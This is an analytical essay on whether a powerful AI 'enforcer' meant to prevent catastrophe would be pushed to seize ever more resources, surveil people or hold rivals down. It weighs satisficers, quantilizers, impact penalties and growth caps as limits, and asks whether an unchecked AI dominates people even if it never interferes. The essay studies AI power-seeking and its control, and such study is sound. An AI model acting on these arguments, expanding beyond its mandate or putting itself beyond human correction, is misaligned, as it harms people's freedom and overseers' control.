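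Refusing to trade is harder to judge because its effect depends on past dealings. A settlement that has never dealt with the enforcer loses nothing if the enforcer declines to start trading. But if the enforcer has supplied all of the settlement's electricity for fifty years, and nobody there remembers how to build a power station, a sudden stop may leave the settlers much worse off than if the enforcer had never come. Davidson's leader, which might cut everyone's output by two-thirds by suddenly breaking off trade, would do the same kind of harm. A gradual withdrawal would do less harm, and so would a refusal that left the others free to trade among themselves. If the enforcer also stopped them from trading with each other, that would be a blockade, which makes them worse off by all three baselines if they were already doing so.

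Claiming asteroids can hold others down long before the last one is taken. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are a million equally good asteroids, and that a settlement fills one of them and doubles in size every year. If nobody else wants any, the settlement has room to grow for about twenty years. If the enforcer claims 99% of them, 10,000 are left, and the settlement has room for about thirteen. It grows just as fast as it otherwise would until it runs out of room, then stops at a hundredth of the size it could have reached. The claim has the same effect as a law limiting the settlers to 10,000 asteroids, which anyone would recognize as a ceiling.

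An enforcer can drastically limit its rivals' final size without changing their growth rate. Locke's "enough" has to mean enough for them to keep growing, and a party that doubles every year soon needs a great deal. A claim to an unused asteroid means little unless the enforcer is willing to stop settlers from landing there. Stopping them means using force against people who are trying to expand, even if the enforcer has never visited their homes.

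Dividing new resources in proportion to size might seem fairer, but as Davidson notes, it can make a temporary lead permanent. Forethought's essay considers a country with 60% of world output that can claim only 60% of the resources in space, perhaps because the others see what would happen if it took everything. Every country's share then stays the same. Under the same rule, a settlement with a thousandth of the world's output gets a thousandth of the Solar System, however well it might have done later.

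The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick's condition is too easy to satisfy, because it compares private ownership only with leaving things unowned, and people might have done even better under some kind of joint ownership. The objection is more serious in the enforcer's case. If the enforcer prevents a catastrophe that would have killed everyone, it could claim every asteroid and most of the Earth and still satisfy the condition, because nobody would be worse off than without it. A better baseline seems to be what people would have had if an enforcer had prevented the catastrophe and taken only what it needed to do so.

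The distinction between outgrowing rivals and holding them down depends on whether they can still build, learn and own as much as they could have if the enforcer had left the relevant things alone. Comparing their strength with the enforcer's doesn't help, because any enforcer that outgrows its rivals makes them relatively weaker. A rule against making them relatively weaker would therefore forbid outgrowing altogether.

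An enforcer doesn't restrict its rivals' growth when it does its own research, keeps the results to itself, reinvests what it earns, and builds on resources that are still plentiful. It does restrict them when it bans others from selling, sabotages independent discoveries, cuts off someone who has come to depend on it, or claims so much that what remains can't support their growth. The harmless methods work best early on, while unclaimed space is plentiful and rivals have copied little. As the free resources run out, more of the enforcer's growth has to come from things its rivals could have used.

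## Does outgrowing push the enforcer to take all it can?

An enforcer could leave its rivals plenty to grow on if it stopped expanding early enough. A five-step argument suggests that it never would:

1. The mandate requires the enforcer's lead to last.
2. The lead is relative, so the fastest-growing rival sets the pace.
3. The enforcer can't be sure how fast its rivals will grow, and some may be hiding.
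4. More resources always make the lead safer.
5. Nothing in the mandate counts against taking more.

If all of this is true, the enforcer has a reason to take all it can and no reason to stop. Bostrom, Davidson, Christiano and others supply the parts of this argument, but they mostly write about countries or AIs with other goals, so applying it to a limited enforcer is an inference.

### Making the lead last

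At technological maturity, rivals catch up with the leader unless the leader has already claimed resources that nobody owned. In the Forethought essay, Davidson calls this the Grabbing New Resources Argument. The largest such resource is the Sun's energy. Less than a billionth of it reaches Earth, so collecting the rest could raise output about a billionfold if there were enough raw materials.

He imagines that the United States gets far ahead in technology and produces 90% of the world's output. If it takes 90% of the Solar System's resources before the others catch up, it will still be nine times as large as all of them combined once their technology is equal. That is more than enough for an enforcer with a margin of 2. An enforcer with a hundredfold margin would need about 99% of the resources, which is more than its existing 90% share of output.

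Davidson doesn't settle whether a leader could do that. The first to arrive in space may have a large advantage, and the leader might be able to prevent resistance by credibly promising to respect everyone else's sovereignty.

However, these arguments support one very large claim on resources, and the enforcer might not need more after that. If its rivals have nothing left to invent and no free resources to expand into, they can't grow, so an enforcer that already has the margin it needs can keep it without growing. The mandate might also be temporary. Goertzel's Nanny has to stay ahead for 200 years, and a big enough initial lead could last that long without any claim in space.

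The size of the one large claim depends on how far anyone can travel. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how a civilisation could settle other galaxies using technology that known physics allows. It would begin with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. These would power machines that dig up the planet and turn it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun, and each new collector would power more digging. On their assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take about 31 years.

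The collectors could then power the launch of small self-copying machines towards every galaxy within reach. With 30-gram machines and fusion rockets to slow them down on arrival, the launch would use about six hours of the Sun's output. With 500-ton machines, it would use 11,400 years of that output. Either way, the energy used is tiny compared with what the civilisation could gain.

But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are moving out of range. A probe's speed determines how many it can ever reach.

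| Launch speed | Greatest distance, at today's scale | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4 billion light-years | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | 13 billion light-years | 4.1 billion |

So even maximal acquisition would end somewhere, although four billion galaxies is hardly a modest limit.

The same expansion means that some rivals could escape permanently. Sandberg points out in *Space races* (2018) that a group with enough of a head start can settle where the other group can never reach it. If both have the same top speed, the group that left presumably couldn't come back either, since the distance is growing for both. An enforcer meant to protect people at home could then ignore that group, but one meant to prevent catastrophe everywhere would have lost control of it for good. The enforcer could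 prevent this only by getting to those places first.

### Keeping up with the fastest

Even if most people would rather enjoy their wealth than reinvest it, an enforcer may not be able to grow at a relaxed pace, because a rival that reinvests everything could still gain on it. In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI starts with 1% of all resources and puts everything into gaining influence over the long-term future. People have the other 99% but use only a tenth of it that way. The AI then gets 1 part in 10.9 of the long-term influence, or about 9%, which Christiano rounds to 10%. He regards this as a one-time advantage that leaves the basic strategy-stealing argument intact. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

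The advantage is one-time if people use up nine-tenths of their wealth once and then invest as carefully as the AI does, because each side's share of wealth then stays constant. If they spend part of their income every year, the gap keeps widening. The enforcer would lose ground in the same way by spending on enforcement. If it and a rival can both earn 10% a year, but the enforcer spends a tenth of its income on patrols while the rival saves everything, the enforcer grows by 9% a year and its lead halves in about 76 years. This happens even if millions of other settlements spend freely.

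Competition in space might weed out everyone who doesn't expand quickly. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models a wave of colonists who land at star systems, build up resources and send out "seeds" to settle other systems. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty system, so whoever arrives first gets it. Colonists differ in what they want, and each colony chooses its own strategy. Eventually, the colonies at the front of the wave are descended from those that moved as fast as they could sustain, because slower ones have fallen behind.

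The leaders' growth is mostly wasted. If colonies at the front could multiply, they could trade some of that growth for speed and pull ahead. In equilibrium, therefore, only one of all the seeds launched from a system survives to settle another. Colonies also have to put a lot of resources into toughening their seeds against dust and radiation. If one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip, doubling its toughness raises the odds to one in a million, and doubling it again to one in a thousand.

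Bostrom uses Hanson's model as a reason to want a singleton, which could prevent such a race. An enforcer that leaves everyone free to expand and tries to outgrow them joins the race instead. To stay in front, it has to sacrifice as much as the most reckless colonists do.

That would be a serious problem, but the race may be less wasteful than Hanson's model suggests. His colonists make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to distant galaxies and could settle nearly every reachable star in two or three generations. Sandberg also calculates that launching probes at very high speed would take few resources compared with those the probes would reach. He still thinks early conflicts could be disastrous, because most of the value of the universe's resources may come from using them in the far future, and using them too early could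 reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰.

A fast-growing rival also matters only once it threatens the minimum lead the enforcer needs. If the enforcer is a thousand times as strong as a rival, needs to stay at least a hundred times as strong, and grows by 9% a year to the rival's 10%, it can wait about 250 years before acting. The fastest rival eventually determines how fast the enforcer must grow, but an enforcer with a large lead can use some of that time to find out whether the rival is dangerous.

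### Preparing for growth it can't predict

Sometimes the enforcer won't know how fast a rival is growing. Suppose its best guess is 10% a year, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the enforcer also grows by 10%, there is a 50% chance that the rival is growing faster. To lower that risk, the enforcer has to grow by more than 10%. The table gives the growth rate it needs for several levels of risk, both in this case and when better information has cut the standard deviation to 1 point.

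| Accepted chance that the rival grows faster | Growth needed, standard deviation 5 | Growth needed, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 21.6% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 1 in a million | 33.8% | 14.8% |
| None | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

If the rival actually grows by 10% a year for twenty years, the extra growth would leave an enforcer that kept to a one-in-a-hundred risk about seven times further ahead than when it started. An enforcer that kept to one in a million would be about fifty times further ahead. Other people would see an AI expanding enormously to guard against a danger that never appeared. Any risk tolerance above zero still gives the enforcer a finite target, but a demand for certainty doesn't, because a normal distribution has no highest value.

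The figures are for a rival with one steady growth rate that the enforcer doesn't know. If the rival's rate varied independently from year to year, good and bad years would mostly cancel, and the enforcer could keep the risk over twenty years to one in a hundred by growing about 12.6% a year. The enforcer could also revise its estimate as it watched the rival, and slow down if the rival turned out to be growing slowly.

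The enforcer also needs to grow faster if it has many rivals or must keep its lead permanently. If it has a thousand independent rivals and wants only a 1% chance that any of them outpaces it, it can accept a chance of only about one in 100,000 for each, which takes 31% growth. An enforcer that accepts a 1% risk every century has a 63% chance of failing within 10,000 years. To keep its total risk below 1% forever, it could allow itself 0.5% in the first century and half as much in each century after that. The growth it needs would then rise from about 23% in the first century to 31% in the tenth, even if its rivals became no more dangerous.

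The normal distribution may also understate the chance of extreme cases. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rival has made a breakthrough and doubles every month. An enforcer that tolerates a one-in-a-hundred risk can nearly ignore this, since it needs to grow 21.8% a year instead of 21.6%. One that tolerates only a one-in-a-million risk has to prepare for the breakthrough by growing more than four-thousandfold a year. How much the enforcer takes then depends almost entirely on how much risk it tolerates.

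A hidden rival is even harder to plan for. Sandberg finds that when two technologically mature groups race for the same destinations from the same starting point, the one with more resources wins unless the other surprises it. The stronger group can copy the weaker group's every move and use its extra resources to make its probes faster. The weaker group would therefore benefit from launching early and in secret, or from concentrating on a few targets without revealing which.

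Unclaimed resources close to home can also help a weaker group. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes to a destination 200 light-years away, and they arrive after 240 years at 83% of light speed. A weaker group can manage only 55% of light speed, which would take 361 years. But if it first settles nearby systems and collects energy, then uses everything for one fast launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To get there first, it has to collect for at least seven years, but forty years is too long.

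Sandberg calls this a major strategic mistake by the stronger group, since it could have claimed the nearby systems itself before launching. This is probably the best argument that an enforcer should take everything around it, because even a rival with a quarter of the enforcer's resources might overtake it by using whatever it left behind.

### When more stops being safer

The most general reason for an AI to keep taking resources, which applies even without a rival, is that it can never be completely certain it has met its goal. Bostrom imagines telling an AI to make a million paperclips and then stop. Because the AI might have miscounted, counting again is worth slightly more to it than stopping, and so is building more equipment to count with. He calls the result infrastructure profusion, where an AI converts more and more of the world into facilities for a modest goal. *Superintelligence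 12*, a post for a reading group on his book, makes the same point with a goal of ten paperclips.

An enforcer that tries to maximise its chance of keeping its lead has the same incentive. If it is 99.9999% sure of staying ahead, taking another asteroid might raise that to 99.99999%. The gain is tiny, but the enforcer will take the asteroid if it has no reason not to.

But expansion can put the lead at risk. Rivals that would have ignored a small enforcer may form an alliance against a growing one. The enforcer also has more territory to guard and more copies of itself to keep loyal to the same goal. Some resources are too far away to help. A galaxy a million light-years away can't contribute to a fight in the next century, and Sandberg notes that the ability to enforce coordination disappears over large distances.

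These effects could give the enforcer a reason to stop growing. Suppose its chance of losing to a hidden rival is 1% at its present size and falls in inverse proportion to its size, while its chance of provoking an attack that defeats it is 0.01% now and rises in proportion to its size. The total risk is then lowest at ten times its present size, where each danger contributes 0.1%. If it grew a hundredfold, the risk would be back to about 1%.

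Such a stopping point may not last. If the enforcer becomes so strong that provoking its rivals is only a hundredth as dangerous, its best size becomes a hundred times the original. Fear of resistance no longer restrains the enforcer once others can't resist, even though it then has the least need to grow.

Physical limits set a firmer stopping point in some cases. As probes approach the fastest speed that dust and radiation allow, more energy adds almost nothing to their speed. Sandberg thinks sending huge numbers of them makes sense only if the trip is so dangerous that most would be lost, or if there is a race at the speed limit and each extra probe adds a chance of arriving first. He also assumes that nobody can gain by seizing claimed territory, because a civilisation that can turn matter into energy could burn everything it owns before an invader arrived, and the invader would have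 used up its own resources for nothing.

If that is right, an enforcer can hold its own territory without a huge surplus. But Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources, and an enforcer could be one. If it attacked to stop the owners from building something, it would succeed even if they destroyed the whole territory. More resources might therefore still help it do its job, though the people who lived there would suffer terribly.

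More resources, then, don't always make a lead safer. But a weaker and still troubling claim holds, which is that a very capable enforcer could probably find something more worth taking at almost any size short of the physical limits.

### Stopping at good enough

The obvious solution is to tell the enforcer to stop once it is safe enough. This would make it a satisficer, an agent that accepts any result above a set level, rather than a maximiser, which always looks for the best result. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of a satisficer that values each paperclip at 1 and aims for an expected value of 9. It reaches this target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips.

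Armstrong worries that a satisficer able to modify itself could easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. An enforcer told to be 99% sure of keeping its lead could work out the smallest force that would be enough, or it could build a machine that takes everything it can. Either plan would satisfy the instruction, and the second may be much easier to find.

This shows that a satisficer might do something extreme, but not that it must. If its only goal is to meet the target, it has no preference between the two plans, and its choice depends on design details that the target doesn't specify. Armstrong seems to have found this problem hard to solve. GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* page, which collects posts on the subject, lists four more by him from March and April 2015, including *Defining a limited satisficer*.

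It would help a great deal to also instruct the enforcer to choose, from all the plans that are safe enough, the one that takes the least. With a one-in-a-hundred tolerance in the earlier example, it would grow by 21.6% and no faster. It would still be a maximiser in a sense, but it would be trying to stay small. "Least" would still be hard to define. If the instruction counts only what the enforcer owns, it could leave people owning every factory and persuade or pressure them into doing what it wants.

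### Penalties, quantilizers and caps

The argument for maximal acquisition depends on the premise that nothing in the mandate counts against taking more. Read plainly, a minimal mandate does count against it, because it requires the enforcer to interfere as little as possible. But this requirement limits what the enforcer takes only if it covers uninhabited asteroids as well as towns, and only if it can sometimes outweigh safety. If preventing catastrophe always comes first, the smallest improvement in safety justifies taking any amount.

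So the mandate needs to say how bad a catastrophe is compared with taking more of the Solar System. It could, for instance, count a catastrophe as a million times as bad as taking 1% of the Solar System. The enforcer would then take another 1% only if that lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in a million. People may well be reluctant to set such a number, but an enforcer without one would act as though it were infinite, and would take more for any reduction in risk, however small.

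Bostrom allows that a goal which penalises wide-ranging effects might give an AI a reason to stop, and several researchers have tried to design such a goal. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein (2017) proposed measuring an AI's impact by comparing the world with how it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2020) penalise an AI for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals. That would discourage it from collecting resources, since resources are useful for almost anything.

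Neither idea is easy to apply to an enforcer. Preventing the end of humanity is an enormous impact, so a strict penalty on impact would lead the enforcer to let the catastrophe happen. The designers therefore have to exempt the impact they want without exempting everything the enforcer might do to bring it about. Turner's penalty applies more directly to power, but the enforcer needs power to stay ahead. A large penalty makes it fall behind, while a threat of extinction outweighs a small one.

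Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits how hard an AI tries. It starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, and picks at random from, for example, the best 1% instead of taking the best one. If an ordinary decision-maker would have a one-in-a-billion chance of trying to seize the Solar System, this quantilizer's chance is at most a hundred times that, or one in ten million. But the guarantee is only as good as the set of ordinary actions, and no human has ever policed a superintelligence, so there are no human examples of that job to draw on. The AI would also settle for good plans while its rivals looked for the best ones.

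One could cap the enforcer's growth. In the earlier example, the enforcer has a thousandfold lead and needs a hundredfold margin. If its rival grows by 10% a year, a 9% cap preserves that margin for about 250 years, a 5% cap for about 50, and a ban on any growth for 24. A cap is therefore a reasonable safeguard for an enforcer with a short term of office, but a permanent enforcer would eventually lose its margin unless someone also limited its rivals.

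The cap could instead be, say, 150 times the strength of the strongest rival the enforcer knows of. The enforcer would then grow only when a rival did. But a rival could exploit this rule by hiding most of its strength. The enforcer would stay small, and might discover too late that its lead was smaller than it thought.

### Doubts about power-seeking in general

Some philosophers doubt that intelligent machines would seek power as readily as Bostrom's examples suggest. J. Dmitri Gallow describes an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, so taking over the world first would only delay it. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he considers agents with randomly selected desires and finds that rationality biases them towards leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open later. He doesn't find a general bias towards acquiring resources.

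The milk example depends partly on whether the task has a deadline. Without one, an AI might deliver the milk and then spend centuries checking that it had arrived. If it must deliver the milk within ten minutes and nothing afterwards matters, it has no reason to keep checking. An enforcer's mandate could likewise run for a fixed term, which would remove any incentive to prepare for later centuries. The enforcer would still have reason to reduce its risk during the term.

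Gallow's result is only partly reassuring, because nobody chooses an enforcer's goal at random. An enforcer has to stay stronger than others to do its job, so it needs power whether or not intelligent agents in general do. Even the bias towards leaving less to chance could lead it to expand.

Christian Tarsney reaches a more mixed conclusion in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He thinks the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but often predicts little, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A dominant enforcer would be such an agent almost by definition.

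### Whether holding rivals down removes the pressure

If the trouble comes from having to keep ahead of growing rivals, an enforcer might avoid it by stopping their growth. Goertzel makes a similar argument in reply to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which is often cited for the claim that almost any AI would seek resources and power. He considers the paper's arguments mainly evolutionary, so he thinks they apply to an AI competing for survival against others about as clever and strong as itself. The Nanny would have no such competitors, because one of its goals would be to stay ahead of everyone.

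This answers the argument from competition well. If the ceiling works, an enforcer doesn't have to grow by 21.6% a year in case its neighbour is growing unusually fast. But Bostrom's paperclip AI has no competitors and still keeps building, to be more certain. The Nanny could keep expanding its surveillance for the same reason.

Goertzel allows for two exceptions: someone might get past the Nanny's defences and build a comparable AI, or the Nanny might meet alien minds. Nobody can rule out either in advance. To keep looking for a secret project, the Nanny would have reason to add more cameras, more inspectors and more computers to analyse what they find. If ten times as much surveillance cuts the chance of missing a project to a tenth, getting from one in a hundred to one in a million takes 10,000 times as much. A Nanny that required certainty would therefore keep expanding for ever, as would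 an enforcer that outgrew its rivals.

Surveillance may have a natural limit that growth lacks, since an enforcer that already watches everything can't watch more. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might become permanently stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies prevented every internal challenge. It could reach that point while owning very little of the Solar System. But the pressure to take everything would then apply to people's lives instead of resources, and people would have no privacy and perhaps no freedom of thought.

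Such a system is also stable only if nobody can leave. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) examine what happens in space when powerful groups try to restrain weaker ones or police pursue criminals. They think competing groups would most likely either flee at a large fraction of light speed or expand to claim as much as they could. A strict enforcer gives its rivals a reason to flee, and it may have trouble catching them. If they leave at half the speed of light and the enforcer sets out ten years later at 80% of light speed, it catches them after about 17 years of pursuit, about 13 light-years from home. If both sides travel at the same top speed, the enforcer never catches them.

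A ceiling on growth at home doesn't help much if a ship can carry a copy of a dangerous AI to a star system where nobody enforces the ceiling. To prevent this, the enforcer could guard every possible launch site, which means more surveillance. Or it could occupy the places that fugitives might go, which is the same expansion that holding rivals down was supposed to make unnecessary.

The enforcer can't hold down alien rivals until it meets them, so it can prepare for them only by growing. It may never meet any. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than two and a half million galaxies, and none seems to have come. Sandberg's later paper adds that if civilisations are rare enough, the expansion of the universe will keep them apart. An enforcer that accepted a small risk of meeting alien rivals could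 stay near home. If it accepted no risk at all, it would have a reason to claim every galaxy it could reach, even if it held down every human rival.

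## Is a very powerful enforcer overreaching if it rarely interferes?

Suppose an enforcer took most of what it could reach and then left everyone alone. Overreach means holding or using more power than the mandate needs or justifies. Whether this enforcer overreaches depends on which kind of excess we count: interfering more than its mandate requires, holding more power than its mandate requires, or taking things that other people have a claim to.

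### Three kinds of overreach

Interference is the easiest sign of overreach to count. An enforcer that outgrows its rivals and has never stopped anyone scores perfectly on this measure. One that holds rivals down interferes constantly, but this is overreach only if it could do its job with less interference. Inspecting laboratories daily looks necessary if the enforcer is barely stronger than they are, but excessive if it could have grown so strong that no laboratory would ever threaten it, at least if growth can deal with the danger.

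An enforcer that rarely interferes can still be overreaching if it holds far more power than it needs. Suppose people hold 100 units of resources between them and have the same technology as the enforcer. (These figures and the ones below are invented.) If the enforcer must be twice as strong as everyone else together, it needs 200 units. If it has 10,000, it has fifty times what it needs today. It could justify the surplus by saying that people's resources might grow fiftyfold, but if it kept them at 100 units, it would never need the extra 9,800.

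Growth and inspections can each make the other unnecessary, so each strategy makes the other look excessive. An instruction to do no more than the mandate needs doesn't determine which one to use until someone decides whether to keep interference or power low.

It is harder to settle whether a very powerful enforcer violates people's claims to resources. If it keeps its lead by outgrowing others, it mostly takes things that nobody owns, which under the Lockean proviso wrongs people only if too little is left for them. If it holds others down, it often takes or disables things they already own, such as chips and factories. The owner of a dismantled laboratory has a clearer grievance than a settler who reaches an asteroid and finds it taken, though the asteroid may be worth far more.

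### A despot who leaves people alone

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin describes a "negative" sense of freedom, in which people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with what they do. Merely being unable to do something, such as jump ten feet into the air, doesn't make a person unfree in this sense. Berlin has human interference in mind, but it seems natural to count interference by an AI too.

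Negative freedom depends on how much control there is, not on who has it, so Berlin thinks it is compatible with some kinds of autocracy. A democracy can take away many of its citizens' liberties, while a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects free to do a great deal. The despot may be unjust and encourage wild inequality, but his subjects are free in this sense as long as he doesn't restrict them.

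An enforcer that owns most of the Solar System and never intervenes is much like this despot. By Berlin's standard it does little wrong, and outgrowing rivals is clearly better than holding them down, because every inspection, ban and cap reduces someone's freedom. Berlin accepts that coercion is sometimes needed to prevent a greater evil, but an enforcer that holds rivals down has to keep justifying its coercion on those grounds, while one that never intervenes has no coercion to justify.

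Berlin's remarks on poverty complicate this verdict. A poor man may be as unable to buy bread as he would be if a law forbade it. For Berlin, he is unfree rather than just unlucky if other people's arrangements caused his poverty, even if nobody intended it. A settler who cannot expand because the enforcer has claimed every asteroid could make the same complaint. The enforcer therefore avoids overreaching only while it leaves others enough resources to grow.

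### A doorkeeper who never shuts the door

Berlin compares a free choice to a set of open doors. Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors at will. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, people walk through only with permission. Roman republicans likewise thought that a slave whose kindly master let him do as he liked for years was still not free.

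Pettit calls this kind of freedom non-domination. One party dominates another's choice to the extent that it can interfere at its own discretion, easily and at little risk to itself. Interfering can mean blocking an option, penalizing it, or misleading the other party about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, domination comes in degrees and can exist even where nobody has total power.

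In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow (2023) applies the idea to superintelligence. He begins with AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that once computers had control, they might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Much AI safety research aims to make that master kind, but Sparrow answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that citizens are free under a government only if they can check its power, ultimately by overthrowing it. People presumably couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, so it would dominate them however well it treated them. He concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real prospect has a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

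By this standard, the giant's record of leaving people alone doesn't excuse it, because its unchecked ability to interfere is itself the wrong. But that doesn't automatically make holding rivals down better. An enforcer that keeps a hundredfold lead by capping everyone else can interfere just as easily as one that keeps the same lead by growing, and it also does interfere. Pettit says non-interference is still useful for comparing two regimes that do equally well or badly on domination, which would favour the giant.

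Non-domination favours holding rivals down only if doing so lets the enforcer stay weak enough for people to overrule. Suppose again that people hold 100 units of resources, but that the largest faction likely to build a forbidden AI holds 10. An enforcer that has to be twice as strong as this faction needs 20 units, or 17% of all resources. The people outside the faction, with 90 units, could overpower it. If the enforcer had to be twice as strong as everyone together, it would need 200 units, and nobody could overpower it.

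The 20-unit enforcer has to stop factions from growing or merging, so it will probably inspect a lot. It also deliberately leaves everybody else, acting together, able to rival it, so its mandate depends on their willingness to keep it. This means it is not a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

Pettit describes three ways for people to control a government without overthrowing it. They can limit officials in advance, for example with entrenched rights. They can challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. They can also choose who holds office, or set the terms on which others are appointed. An inspector could work under all three kinds of control, with published rules, appeals for the owners of closed laboratories, and an elected body that decides what to ban. To pass Pettit's "tough-luck test", a decision must be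 one that people who dislike it can put down to bad luck and not to a hostile or indifferent will. The owner of a closed laboratory might be able to do that after a fair hearing, but a settler living beside the giant has no decision to appeal against and no say in what it does next.

Pettit's defence of the state also doesn't work for the giant, because somebody would have to build such an enforcer. He thinks that being inescapable isn't enough to make states dominate people, since no agent created the worldwide system of states and it emerged from many separate actions.

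### What each side can say back

A defender of Berlin can reply that if the mere ability to interfere took away freedom, no minority would be free, because people strong enough to remove the enforcer when they unite are also strong enough to crush any minority. Pettit responds to a similar objection from the philosopher Thomas Simpson by arguing that such a power needs general support, which people could muster only for complaints against their government. That seems optimistic, since majorities have often united against a minority.

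One can also accept that the giant dominates people but deny that this is so bad. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that Sparrow's argument applies equally well to a perfectly good God, so anyone who accepts it should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks we should want optimal freedom instead of the most freedom possible. In his example, a decadent future humanity decides to protect its luxuries by destroying every alien civilisation that might build a superintelligence. If humanity's own AI can never act against human interests, the attack goes ahead, but an AI that can do so would stop it. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates us in it. He also notes that parents dominate their children, and that taking away their power to do so would harm the children more than it helped them.

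Luck's argument suits an enforcer with a minimal mandate. Few people would object to being dominated over building plagues. But the giant's power isn't confined to plagues, and Luck's conclusion depends on its being held by an agent that would leave people as much freedom as it properly could. He says he isn't particularly confident that a superintelligence would do this.

The best republican reply is that people may change their plans to avoid interference, even if none ever comes. Sparrow expects that people would try to please a superintelligence, much as dogs and cats work to please us, and would find it harder to make plans when a superior might react badly. If the AI has never intervened, perhaps nobody has tried anything dangerous, or perhaps researchers have dropped hundreds of harmless projects for fear that it might object. By Berlin's standard, nobody has lost any freedom in either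 case, because the AI blocked no one's options. But Berlin himself rejected the idea that a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison, and it seems just as odd that people could stay free by learning never to annoy a powerful AI.

The builders of an enforcer might try to make it incapable of wanting anything outside its mandate. Sparrow agrees that this might preserve human freedom, but he wonders whether something with such limits would count as an intelligent agent. Luck replies, convincingly, that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Sparrow also raises two worries that have no easy answer. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he warns that fixed goals would lock in any mistake in them.

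### The giant and the inspector

In two hypothetical worlds, an enforcer has to prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence. In both, people hold 100 units of resources and technology is equal. In one world, the enforcer is a giant that holds 10,000 units, which is most of the Solar System, and has never intervened. In the other, the enforcer is an inspector that holds 20 units and visits every laboratory each day.

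Suppose first that the enforcer's goals are slightly wrong. For example, it might count any society with its own large fusion plant as a rival. Nobody would find this out until someone built such a plant, and then nothing could resist the enforcer's response. A long record without wrongful interventions is weak evidence against such a flaw. If the enforcer had a 3% chance of wrongly intervening in any given year, there would still be about a 5% chance that it went a century without doing so.

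The inspector's mistakes show up much sooner. If it visits 100,000 laboratories every day and wrongly closes one in a thousand of them in its first week, a hundred owners have reason to complain, and people can correct the rule while the damage is small.

But some of the inspector's mistakes would be nearly invisible. If it banned a technique that would have cured a disease, nobody would develop the cure or know what they had lost. The inspector isn't a singleton, but its bans apply everywhere, so no outside society is left to correct its mistakes in those areas. Bostrom fears the same loss under a bad singleton. Under the giant, societies can still try different medicines, economies and laws, learn from one another's failures, and correct anything except the giant itself.

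I̶f
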